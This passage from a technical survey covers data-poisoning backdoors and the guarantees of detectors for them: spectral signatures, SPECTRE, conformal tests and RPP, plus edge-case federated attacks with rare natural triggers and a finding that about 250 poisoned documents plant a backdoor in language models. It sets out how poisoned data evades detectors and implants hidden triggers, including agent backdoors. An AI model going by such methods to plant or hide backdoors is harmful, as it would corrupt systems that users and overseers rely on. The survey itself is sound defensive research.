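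That proof uses uniform inputs only to ensure that the single changed input has mass 2⁻ⁿ. The same steps prove the result for any distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample, as long as no single input has more than negligible mass. So run-time detection can be computationally hard for non-uniform data, even when the detector has the trigger. However, the original task in this proof is to reproduce random-looking labels, which is very different from recognising planes.

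The paper's defence for decision trees relies more on uniformity. The defender only counts the questions the tree asks about the suspect input before reaching a leaf and giving an answer. Two trees that disagree on x* also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. If the leaves have depths a and b, these inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of uniform data, so a very rare disagreement requires a deep leaf. Clean inputs seldom reach a deep leaf. For example, in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million uniform inputs reach a depth above 30.

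Depth no longer measures rarity when the features are correlated. Suppose two yes/no features have opposite values except once in a million draws, when both are "yes". One tree returns the first feature, and another returns the opposite of the second. They disagree only when both features are "yes", but each tree tests just one feature, so the depth check doesn't flag the difference. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a similar defence might work for non-uniform data but don't prove it.

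### Poisoning as a learning algorithm

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an adversary who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned data. The trigger rule V gives 1 for inputs that should activate the backdoor and 0 for all others. The adversary draws m inputs from a distribution D and labels them according to V. Nothing else in training may depend on V, including the network's design and the random numbers. The adversary can choose D but must measure the backdoor's success on D as well.

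Let ε₁ be the share of triggers on which the trained model's backdoor fails to activate, and ε₀ the share of other inputs on which it activates by mistake. The lemma states that the training procedure, followed by a check of whether the backdoor activates, is an efficient learning algorithm for V, with

error ≤ ε₁·Pr(V = 1) + ε₀·Pr(V = 0).

The proof shows that training on the poisoned data and then checking the model's behaviour is a learning algorithm for V. Such an algorithm takes examples labelled by V and returns a program that predicts V on new inputs. Training and checking does this because only the labels depend on V. The program's two kinds of mistake are the backdoor's two kinds of failure, so the program's error rates equal the backdoor's failure rates.

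A defender with m labelled examples of their own can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule as accurately as the adversary installed it. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient adversary can install it by this kind of poisoning. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can affect the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested both sides on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. An input satisfied one rule if the number in a secret position was at least 512. It satisfied a harder rule if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Recovering this kind of rule is a cryptographic problem when the lists are long, but 16 numbers are too few for that, so the experiment mainly tests what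 ordinary network training can learn.

Another experiment used three published attacks on text, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choice. The table gives the average accuracy over the four models with 10,000 training triggers. Triggers and other inputs count equally, so guessing scores 50%.

| Trigger rule | Adversary's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
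| One secret position | 90% | 89% |
| Secret weights on all positions | about 50% | 50% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word choice | 90% | 88% |

With the harder rule, the adversary's models scored 82–87% on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

Kaneko also varied the difficulty by using rules that require k particular strings to appear together in a text, with k from 1 to 10, and tried six training-set sizes from 30 to 10,000 examples. The adversary and the defender never differed by more than one step, about a factor of three, in the training-set size they needed for 95% accuracy. These defenders were given correct labels.

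Another group of defenders started with only the backdoored model, used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, and labelled each one by the model's response. They did equally well for one or two strings and needed about one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Triggers that combine more strings are also much rarer in ordinary text. If each string appeared independently in one text in 100, all ten would appear together in one text in 10²⁰.

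### Where rarity escapes the lemma

The lemma gives the defender as many labelled examples as the adversary had. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the model doesn't provide representative triggers, and that an adversary can make them hard to obtain by making them sparse. If one photograph in a million shows a Southwest plane, collecting 100 such photographs by random draws takes about 100 million draws. The adversary can collect them in an afternoon because it knows which airline to search for.

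Overall error is a poor measure for rare groups here, as it is in Manoj and Blum's theorems, because a rule that never flags anything has almost no overall error. Kaneko's formal definition of an unrecoverable backdoor uses overall error with a fixed tolerance, so under natural data no rare trigger could meet it, with or without poisoning. The separate bound on ε₁ avoids this problem, but only for a defender who has the triggers. The experiment with number lists doesn't test rarity, because half of all possible lists are triggers.

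The proof also assumes that someone can efficiently check whether the backdoor has activated. Checking is easy in the experiments, where every trigger produces the same strange sentence. It is harder when a classifier labels a Southwest plane "truck", because real trucks get that label too. The defender then needs another source of correct labels, such as a trusted classifier.

Recovering the rule is also a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger or picking out the poisoned examples. An approximate rule may be of little use for picking out poisoned examples. In the secret-position experiment, one model's backdoor activated on 87% of triggers and 5% of other inputs. If a defender applied a rule with those rates to a training set of 100 poisoned and 49,900 clean examples, it would flag about 87 poisoned examples and 2,500 clean ones.

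The lemma does not cover poisoned inputs that the adversary designs with a secret key, because the inputs as well as the labels then carry information. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness this way. Hiding the changes would be possible in principle, since Sparse PCA is a problem about datasets. If clean inputs are vectors of independent standard normal numbers, an adversary could replace them with vectors that vary slightly more along a secret sparse direction. Under the Sparse PCA assumption, no efficient detector could reliably notice the replacement. Proving that poisoned training sets are hard to detect would also require showing that training on those vectors produces a backdoor.

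## Conditions under which poisoned examples can provably be found

Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could be undetectable, because spectral methods find poisoned examples. The original spectral method provably works if the poisoned examples lie far enough from the clean ones in the network's internal representations. Later detectors have guarantees under other conditions. Rare subpopulations are a problem for all of these detectors.

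### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, examines the training set one label at a time:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For every example with a given label, record its representation, which is the list of numbers that one of the network's later layers computes. Subtract the average representation for that label.
3. Find the top singular direction, along which these representations vary most.
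4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the adversary could have poisoned, and train a new network on the rest.

The idea is that a backdoored network relies on the trigger to choose the label, so the trigger greatly changes the representation. The same calculation on raw pixels didn't find the poisoned images.

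In the CIFAR-10 tests, the adversary added 250 or 500 images with a small mark to a class of 5,000. One round of deletion left at most seven of the 500 poisoned images, but up to 57 of the 250 in the case where the network had learned the backdoor least well. Even then, the retrained network mislabelled images with the mark about as rarely as a network trained on clean data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code.

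### The distance that the proof requires

Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with one label, and let σ² be the largest variance, in any direction, of either the clean or the poisoned representations. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

distance between their averages ≥ σ√(6/ε).

The score separates poisoned examples from clean ones if, for some cut-off, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples score above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples score below it. The required distance is 24.5σ when 1% of the examples are poisoned and 77.5σ when 0.1% are. For 100 Southwest planes added to 5,000 trucks, it is about 17.5σ.

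The distance grows because a small group has little influence on the top direction. A group with share ε of the data at distance Δ adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along its own direction. At a distance of 10σ, this is 9σ² for a share of 10%, about σ² for 1%, and about 0.1σ² for 0.1%. If the clean data varies more than that in some other direction, the method uses that direction instead.

The published proof omits a small term. With the term restored, the argument still works for shares up to about 5%, so the figures for 1% and 0.1% still hold.

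The condition is sufficient but not necessary. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the averages for two of the attacks with 500 poisoned images were between 2σ and 6σ apart, but the formula requires 8.1σ. The method still left only seven poisoned images in one case and none in the other.

Meeting the condition doesn't ensure that every poisoned example is removed either. Suppose 50 of 5,000 images are poisoned. The lemma allows 49 clean images above the cut-off, and they may outrank every poisoned one. Deleting the top 75 images would then leave 24 poisoned ones.

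The finite-sample version of the lemma requires a larger distance, σ√(10/ε), which is 100σ when the share ε is 0.1%. It also requires the number of examples n to be at least of order d·ln(n)/ε, where d is the length of the representation. With d = 100 and the constant factor left out, that is about 120,000 examples with the same label at a share of 1%, and 1.4 million at 0.1%.

### An honest group leaves the same signature

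The lemma holds for any large group and any small one, whether or not an attacker planted the small one. CIFAR-10's 30 green cars make up 0.6% of its cars. If their average representation were 32σ from that of the other cars, the lemma would guarantee that the method singles them out.

A rare group of honest images can also hide a poisoned group from detection. For example, a class might contain 4,850 ordinary images, 100 honest images of a rare kind and 50 poisoned images. If the two small groups lie 30σ from the ordinary images in perpendicular directions, where σ² is the variance within each group, the honest group adds about 18σ² to the variance in its direction and the poisoned group adds about 9σ² in its own. The direction of greatest variance therefore points toward the honest group, and all 75 deleted images come from that group.

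This doesn't contradict the lemma, because the honest group counts as clean data and raises the clean variance. That increases the required distance for the poisoned group from 24.5σ to about 106σ.

Tran and colleagues tested a milder form of this problem by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and adding poisoned images of cars. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. The signature was evidently still detectable when the class contained two large clean groups, but neither group was rare.

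Class size affects whether the lemma applies, because the lemma requires ε, the poisoned share of a class, to be below one half. Fifty poisoned images are 1% of a class of 5,000 but two-thirds of a class with only 25 clean images, so the lemma does not apply to the smaller class.

### Estimating the clean variance first

The plain spectral test fails when the clean data varies widely in a direction unrelated to the backdoor. Suppose the clean standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 1% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 8 in the second direction. The poisoned examples raise the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 1.6, while the variance in the first is 100. The test uses the direction with the most variance, which is the first, so it misses the poisoned examples.

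*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by rescaling the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. The second direction then has the largest variance, and the poisoned examples stand out along it. The method finds the right scale without trusted data by using a robust estimator, which tolerates a limited share of corrupted examples. The final score balances an example's overall distance from the centre against its distance along the top direction.

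In one test on CIFAR-10, the plain spectral method failed when a class contained between 64 and 256 poisoned images. An attack with 125 images worked 63% of the time. SPECTRE removed the backdoor in that test regardless of how many poisoned images were used.

The theorem behind SPECTRE comes from robust statistics and covers only the estimate of the clean data's mean and covariance. If the clean data is Gaussian, on the order of d²/ε² examples are enough for an accurate estimate, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the length of the representations and ε is the poisoned share. For a length of 4,096 and a share of 5%, that is about 7 billion examples. Hayase and colleagues therefore first project the data onto a small number of directions. But at a share of 1%, the formula gives 10,000 examples even for a single direction, twice the size of a CIFAR-10 class.

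Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) later proved in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* that, in a simplified setting, a defence that uses SPECTRE as its filter keeps a model from learning a backdoor with an added pattern. They call this the first theoretical justification for defences based on robust covariance. Removing most of the poison may still not be enough. In their experiments with 3% malicious users, the few poisoned contributions that slipped through in each round added up, and over 12,000 rounds the backdoor defeated every existing defence they tested.

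Rare honest groups violate the Gaussian assumption. Hayase and colleagues warn that directions in which clean data is heavy-tailed can cause errors in the estimator. In the example with two small groups, an ideal robust estimator would exclude both when measuring the clean variance, so both would stand out after rescaling. With the setting Hayase and colleagues used, SPECTRE's score would weight the honest group's direction about seven times as heavily, because that group is larger. All 75 deleted images would again be honest.

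### Attacks that leave little separation

Under many attacks, poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's representations, but the attacks of Qi and colleagues show that an adversary can largely avoid this separation.

Spectral signatures can miss poisoned examples even when the poisoning rate isn't low. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested them on a set of about 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. At that rate, the lemma requires a separation of only about 7σ. Spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half for one pair, even though the defender was told which class to examine. The paper attributes the failure to the small distance between the poisoned images and the rest of the class.

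### Comparing a suspect dataset with a clean one

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the condition on distance with exchangeability. A sequence of examples is exchangeable if reordering it doesn't change its probability. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable, so this condition doesn't require uniform data.

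The defender chooses a score for how strange an example is, such as how low a probability a trained network assigns to its label. If a new example is exchangeable with n earlier ones, its rank among them by this score is equally likely to be any position from first to last. The p-value of a label is the share of the n + 1 examples that are at least as strange as the new input would be with that label. The conformal prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a threshold ε, which here is an error rate and not a share of poison. Under exchangeability, the set includes the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

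The detector computes two such sets of labels for each input, one from a dataset the defender knows is clean and one from the suspect dataset. It raises an alarm if the two sets have no label in common. For a stop sign with a trigger on it, for example, the set from the clean dataset may contain only "stop" and the set from the poisoned dataset only "yield".

Esfandiari and colleagues bound the false alarm rate by 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 5%. Their proof assumes that the two datasets are independent after the same test example is added to each, which is impossible unless the test example never varies. Adding the two error rates instead fixes the proof and gives a bound of 2ε, or 10%, without requiring independence.

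Their main theorem states that this test can always separate the two datasets when the poisoning is effective. Poisoning counts as effective if, at some cut-off, the clean data rule out the adversary's label for the triggered input and the poisoned data rule out every other label. The two prediction sets then share no labels, and it follows almost directly that the test raises an alarm. The theorem sets no limit on the adversary's computing power, but it covers only attacks that overturn a confident prediction on an input that the defender tests.

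A natural trigger can fail both conditions. For a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, "truck" may already be a plausible label for a Southwest plane, in which case the attack isn't effective in the theorem's sense. If the clean data rules out "truck", a defender with a photograph of the plane can expose the backdoor, but random draws are unlikely to include such a photograph.

Counting alarms on ordinary inputs doesn't help either. At ε = 1%, the test may raise false alarms on up to 2% of clean inputs. Green cars make up 0.06%, so a backdoor that affected all of them could stay well within that limit.

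### How much clean data the test needs

In the experiments, the defender had a clean copy of the training set. Esfandiari and colleagues say they know of no lower bound on how much clean data the defender needs. A weak bound follows from the smallest possible p-value, which is 1/(n + 1) for n clean examples. A test at ε = 1% therefore needs at least 99 clean examples to rule out any label, and a sample of that size would probably contain no member of a rare group.

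The table gives their results for a small patch on CIFAR-10 images at ε = 5%, measured on 500 patched and 500 clean images that the networks had not seen.

| Poisoning rate | Backdoor works | Patched images missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90.2% | 0% |
| 0.002% | 69% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The lowest poisoning rates understate the number of poisoned images. The researchers patched a new random selection of images in each of 200 passes through the data, so a rate of 0.01% means five images per pass but up to 1,000 in total.

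In the first row, both datasets are clean, yet the test flagged 9.8% of the patched images because they were so unusual that no label was plausible for them. The test could flag an unaltered photograph of a rare subject for the same reason.

The test closest to a natural trigger used an attack that changes the model's answer for one chosen image without altering that image. The attack worked in 35 of 100 trials. The detector missed 9% of cases and had a 3% false alarm rate. The targets were individual CIFAR-10 images, not rare subpopulations.

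### Poison in a set of measure zero

Esfandiari and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out a model that misbehaves only on a set of measure zero, which is a set that has zero mass even though it isn't empty, like a single point on a line. Clean and poisoned examples could then have the same distribution. The researchers are unsure whether real networks allow this.

A rare natural group has positive mass, so it falls outside this caveat, although a small random test would probably miss it anyway.

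The theorem is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem of Pichler and colleagues. The undetectable adversary in that proof does no harm, so the poisoning isn't effective in the sense used here. The conformal test also has a clean dataset for comparison. In the red-hat cat example, the test might show that the hats affect the model's predictions and that the clean copy had none. It couldn't show whether an adversary added the hats or a pet shop began posting such photos after the copy was made.

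### A detector for unequal classes

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, designed a detector for training sets in which some classes are much larger than others. Such sets are easier to attack. On MNIST digits, with 0.3% of examples poisoned and a trigger of fixed size, the backdoor worked 39% of the time when all classes were the same size and 100% of the time when the largest was 100 times the size of the others.

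The defender trains a preliminary network on the suspect data. The detector, Randomized Probability Perturbation, then adds random noise to each training image and records the largest change in any class probability. An image's score is the average of this change over three noisy copies. Triggers tend to survive noise, so the network's output should change less for a poisoned image than for a clean one.

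The detector sets its threshold from the scores of n clean calibration images and flags every training image that scores at or below it. With n = 100 and a target error rate α of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest calibration score. If the clean training images are exchangeable with the calibration images, the false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(n + 1), or about 6%.

The theorem states this limit for each calibration set, but the proof supports it only on average. Under the distribution used in the proof, the true rate exceeds 6% for about 44% of calibration sets of 100 images, and exceeds 10% for about 6% of them.

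The certificate for catching poisoned images has a more serious problem. Lin and colleagues state that RPP is guaranteed to detect any poisoned image whose trigger exceeds a certain length, but their proof assumes an upper limit on the image's score and derives a minimum trigger length. In practice they set that limit to the detection threshold, which amounts to assuming that RPP detects the image, so the proof shows only that detected images have long triggers.

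One counterexample is a classifier that gives the adversary's label only very close to one hidden corner of the input space. The trigger may have to move an image far to reach that corner, but a little noise moves it away, so the score is high and RPP doesn't flag it. Computing the certificate also requires the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have.

### Results by degree of imbalance

The experiments support RPP more strongly than the certificate does. The table compares RPP with spectral signatures on a version of CIFAR-10 with one large class and nine small ones, averaging the reported results over ten attacks.

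| Largest class relative to smallest | Poisoned images RPP found | RPP's false alarms | Poisoned images spectral signatures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9% | 65% |
| 2 | 91% | 11% | 43% |
| 10 | 86% | 11% | 30% |
| 100 | 71% | 13% | 24% |
| 200 | 59% | 13% | 5% |

RPP handles imbalance much better than spectral signatures, though it still misses about 40% of the poisoned images at an imbalance ratio of 200. Its false alarm rate averages well above the 6% limit and reached 31% in one set of tests, probably because the preliminary network was trained on the images under inspection but not on the calibration images, so the two sets aren't exchangeable.

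False alarms matter most when few examples are poisoned. At an imbalance ratio of 200, a dataset with one class of 5,000 images would have nine other classes of 25 images each. If 16 of these 5,225 images were poisoned, a detector with RPP's average detection and false-alarm rates would catch about nine of them and flag nearly 680 clean ones.

Lin and colleagues also tested RPP against two attacks designed to evade it. At an imbalance ratio of 200, RPP detected 47% of the poisoned images in one attack and 60% in the other. Imbalance weakened other guarantees too. Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method, certified 56% of its predictions as correct when the classes were equal in size, but only 15% at a ratio of 200.

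### Unequal classes and rare subpopulations

All triggers in the RPP experiments were added patterns or other artificial changes to the image, including those in the test on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose classes naturally differ in size. RPP found 75–87% of the poisoned images in that test, with false alarm rates of 11–24%. The collection's rare natural groups were part of the clean data and were not used as triggers.

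Rare classes also differ from rare subpopulations within a class. A defender can match the calibration set to the class frequencies, but those frequencies don't give the share of Southwest planes. The false alarm limit is an average over all clean images. At 6% of 50,000 images, it allows 3,000 false alarms, a hundred times the number of green cars, so RPP could flag every green car and stay within the limit.

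It is unclear how RPP would score a Southwest plane labelled "truck". The certificate depends on the trigger's length, which is zero when the adversary adds nothing to the image. The network might keep predicting "truck" under noise, as it does with an added pattern. Or it might have memorised those particular photographs and predict "plane" under slight noise, in which case they would get high scores, as clean images do, and RPP would not separate the two.

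The table sets out each guarantee with its condition, including the strongest-feature detector of Khaddaj and colleagues.

| Guarantee | Condition | Trusted data | Rare subpopulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures separate poisoned from clean examples | Averages at least σ√(6/ε) apart; ε below one half | None, but a cap on the number of poisoned examples | An honest group at the same distance gets the same treatment and can hide a poisoned one |
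| Robust estimation recovers the clean mean and covariance (SPECTRE) | Gaussian clean data; on the order of d²/ε² examples | None, but an estimate of ε | Small honest groups violate the Gaussian assumption; the theorem doesn't cover detection |
| The strongest-feature search finds the poisoned examples | The backdoor is stronger than any other feature with as many examples | None | Fails if an honest rare group is equally strong |
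| The conformal test detects effective poisoning | Exchangeable clean data; the attack overturns a confident prediction on a tested input | A clean dataset; minimum size unknown | Works only if the defender tests a member of the group and the clean data rules out the false label |
| RPP limits false alarms | Calibration images exchangeable with the clean images under inspection | 100 clean images in most tests | Holds on average, so it may flag every member of a rare group |
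| RPP detects long triggers | Stated for triggers above a minimum length, but the proof shows only the converse | Clean images and the trigger itself | Says nothing useful about natural triggers, whose length is zero |

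## Experiments with rare data and the cost to honest minorities

Most of the experiments behind these guarantees used added patterns as triggers. Apart from Jagielski and colleagues' subpopulation attacks, the main tests with natural triggers are in *Attack of the Tails*. Wang and colleagues ran these tests on the models and defences available in 2020, using simulated federated training. In each round, the server sent the shared model to a few users, called clients, and averaged their updates, giving more weight to clients with more data.

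In federated learning, the server has no access to the training data, so the defender can't use the easiest check, which is to look through the images labelled "truck". Some systems also use secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the combined update to the server, so the defender can't compare individual clients' updates either.

### Five rare groups

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rare group | False label | Training examples of the group |
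|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest planes | "truck" | 784 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | Sevens from Swedish church records | "1" | 66 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A random class | 268 |
| Tone of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" | 200 |
| Next word in Reddit comments | 80,000 | 100 or 10 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word | 100 |

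The paper gives both 100 and 10 as the number of Reddit clients per round. The image counts for planes and costumes include rotated copies, so the 784 plane images come from 196 photographs. The test of the plane backdoor used another 49 photographs and their rotations.

Wang and colleagues picked the groups by hand and counted them as rare because the standard datasets don't contain them. They estimated density only for the digits, so absence from the dataset is the only evidence that the other four groups are rare. The experiments therefore test groups that are missing from a dataset, which is a much weaker condition than the exponentially small mass in Proposition 2.

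### Results against the defences

Some of the simulated adversaries could only replace their own training data. Others also controlled how they trained, so they could keep their updates close to the shared model to avoid standing out. In the main comparison, the adversary took part in one round in ten.

| Defence | What the server does | Adversary who changes only data | Adversary who also controls training |
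|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Shrinks updates that exceed a set length | Succeeds, but more slowly | Succeeds |
| RFA | Takes a geometric median, which outliers affect less than an average | Succeeds, but more slowly | Succeeds |
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to the others | Fails | Succeeds, sometimes more strongly than with no defence |
| Multi-Krum | Keeps several such updates and averages them | Fails on images, succeeds on tweets | Succeeds |

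Krum can help an adversary because it adopts one client's update in full. If that update carries the backdoor, no honest updates dilute it.

The results most relevant to poisoned examples are the failures of the adversary who controls only data. Training on mislabelled images of planes changed the model so much that Krum and Multi-Krum rejected the update, which Wang and colleagues list as a weakness of their attack. Their broader claim that edge-case backdoors get past every defence they tested holds only for adversaries who control their own training. The strongest cryptographic results similarly require an adversary who tampers with more than data.

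The researchers also compared adversaries who held all, half or a tenth of the group's examples, with honest clients holding the rest, correctly labelled. On all five tasks, the backdoor weakened as the honest share grew, though it was still fairly strong when the adversary held half. This agrees in direction with Theorem 7.1, where the adversary has to outnumber the group's honest examples. It also shows how rarity helps the adversary, since the rarer the group, the less likely it is that any honest client can correct the false label.

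The researchers varied the attackers' share of all clients from 0.5% to 5%. With a smaller share, the attack took longer but still succeeded if training ran long enough.

### Honest clients with unusual planes

Krum and Multi-Krum reject updates that differ from the rest, and honest clients with unusual data send such updates too. Wang and colleagues tested this by dividing the Southwest photographs among the adversary and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. The ten honest clients made up 5% of all clients, so random selection would have picked one of them about once in 20 rounds. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted their updates, but only when several of them took part in the same round.

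In another test, the researchers spread CIFAR-10 evenly over 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra images of planes from WOW, another airline, with the correct label. With Krum, the Southwest backdoor failed, but the shared model also recognised WOW planes poorly. Without Krum, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor.

The client with the WOW planes may have been rejected partly because it had more data, not only because its content was unusual. An even split gives each client about 556 images, so this client had more than twice as much data as the others. The paper's appendix reports that training on more data moves a model further from its starting point. A control client with 588 extra ordinary images would have separated the two explanations.

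Weak differential privacy, which here means adding a little random noise to the averaged model, had a similar drawback. It could suppress the backdoor, but it also lowered accuracy, and at higher noise levels, accuracy fell further on Southwest planes than on CIFAR-10's own planes.

It is hard to say how far later federated defences improved on this. The SPECTRE-based defence by Wang, Hayase and colleagues came with a proof, but it covered only backdoors that use added patterns. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks and defences, was built because differences between experimental set-ups had prevented fair comparisons.

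### Why small groups give an adversary more power

The conflict between security and fairness to small groups also appears in theory. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves that an adversary can do more damage to fairness when one group is small, whatever learning algorithm the defender uses.

Suppose a bank trains a classifier to approve loans for a majority and a minority, where the minority's share of applicants is P₀. The adversary gains control of each training example with probability α and can replace it with anything, including a different group and label. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, a measure known as demographic parity. The theorem says that for some set of candidate classifiers and any learner, there are a data distribution and an adversary for which, with probability at least 1/2,

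excess error ≥ α/(1 − α)

excess unfairness ≥ α / (2P₀(1 − P₀)(1 − α)).

"Excess" means compared with the best candidate. The bounds hold however much training data there is. These formulas apply while α/(1 − α) is at most 2P₀(1 − P₀). Beyond that point, the bound on excess unfairness is 1, the largest possible value.

A companion theorem covers classifiers that are as accurate as any candidate but still unfair. The lower bound on their excess unfairness is α/(2P₀), again capped at 1. The table shows both bounds when the adversary controls 1% of the data.

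| Minority's share | Excess error | Excess unfairness | Excess unfairness with no loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 1% | 5.6 points | 5 points |
| 1% | 1% | 51 points | 50 points |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100 points | 100 points |

The proof constructs two worlds that the adversary can make look the same. For example, suppose the minority share is 10% and α = 1%. In both worlds, nearly all majority applicants would repay a loan and nearly all minority applicants would not. Two rare types of applicant, C and D, each make up about 0.5% of the total. In one world, C applicants belong to the minority and would repay, while D applicants belong to the majority and would not. In the other world, C and D swap roles.

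The adversary inserts C and D applicants with the group and label they would have in the other world. Each type then appears equally often in both versions, so the two worlds produce training sets with exactly the same distribution. Each candidate classifier approves either C or D. Whichever one the learner picks, it rejects every minority applicant who would have repaid in one of the two worlds.

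This construction is extreme. A direct calculation shows that the correct classifier already has an approval gap of 94.4 points, and the wrong one raises it to 100. The theorem therefore proves that no learner is safe on all data, but not that every dataset with a small minority is this vulnerable. Konstantinov and Lampert also give learners that match the lower bounds up to constant factors when data is unlimited, so the dependence on group size is not a product of the proof.

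The argument does not require uniform data, and the result is stronger when groups are unequal in size. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) notes that Celis and co-authors study a stronger adversary but assume a minimum group size. That assumption avoids the problem of small groups, but long-tailed data has no useful minimum.

### A fixed number of documents in growing data

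Fairness theorems and most detection guarantees measure the adversary's power as a share of the data, but experiments with language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples is sometimes a better measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, usually 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter.

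The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and measured how much less predictable the model's output became when the trigger was present. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones.

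Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The number of poisoned examples isn't the only factor, though. In a smaller experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when each training step contained many of them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

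If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the dataset grows, the poisoning rate ε tends to zero. The spectral-signature guarantee requires a distance of σ√(6/ε) between poisoned and clean examples, which grows as ε shrinks. The table applies this formula to 250 documents of average length, about 420,000 tokens in total, but only as an illustration, because the method was designed for labelled examples, not running text.

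| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Distance the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 410σ |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 760σ |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1,400σ |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,900σ |

Other guarantees fail completely if the number of poisoned examples stays at 250 as the dataset grows. The robust estimation behind SPECTRE needs on the order of 1/ε² examples even in one dimension, where ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. In a dataset of n examples, that is roughly n²/62,500, which exceeds n once the dataset has more than about 62,500 examples. Pichler and colleagues' positive result depends on nε², which shrinks toward zero as n grows.

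False alarms are also a problem. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, 260 billion tokens would make about 155 million documents. A detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate would flag about 155,000 honest documents to find 250 poisoned ones.

But a falling poisoning rate doesn't make poisoned examples undetectable in principle. The general limit on statistical tests depends on the expected number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, and anyone who knows what to look for can easily recognise 250 documents that end in gibberish.

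The constant number of poisoned examples may not carry over to natural triggers, because honest examples of the group compete with the poisoned ones. A natural group that makes up one in a million documents would have about 155 honest members in a dataset of 155 million, and ten times as many in a dataset ten times larger. If models treated such groups as Theorem 7.1 assumes, the adversary would need more poisoned examples as the data grew, but Souly and colleagues didn't test this.

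### Follow-ups in 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden actions in an AI agent, a model that can use software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This threshold is several times higher than 250 documents, so a near-constant count for one behaviour is a poor guide to the count for another. Clean examples kept the backdoor tied to its trigger, so an adversary who adds too much poison loses the backdoor's secrecy.

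Backdoors planted in pretraining also have to survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues left open whether they do, and Anthropic limits the 250-document finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors through three such stages. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the model after all three stages showed the behaviour on 20% of prompts in at least one of 32 attempts. At rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. The exact figures are uncertain because each setting had a single training run, but very sparse poisoning seems much less dangerous when a complex behaviour has to persist.

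Theorists haven't settled whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data is the right variable. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) contrasts the near-constant count with a scaling law by Subramanyam and co-authors that depends on the poisoned fraction.

### Strength against detectability

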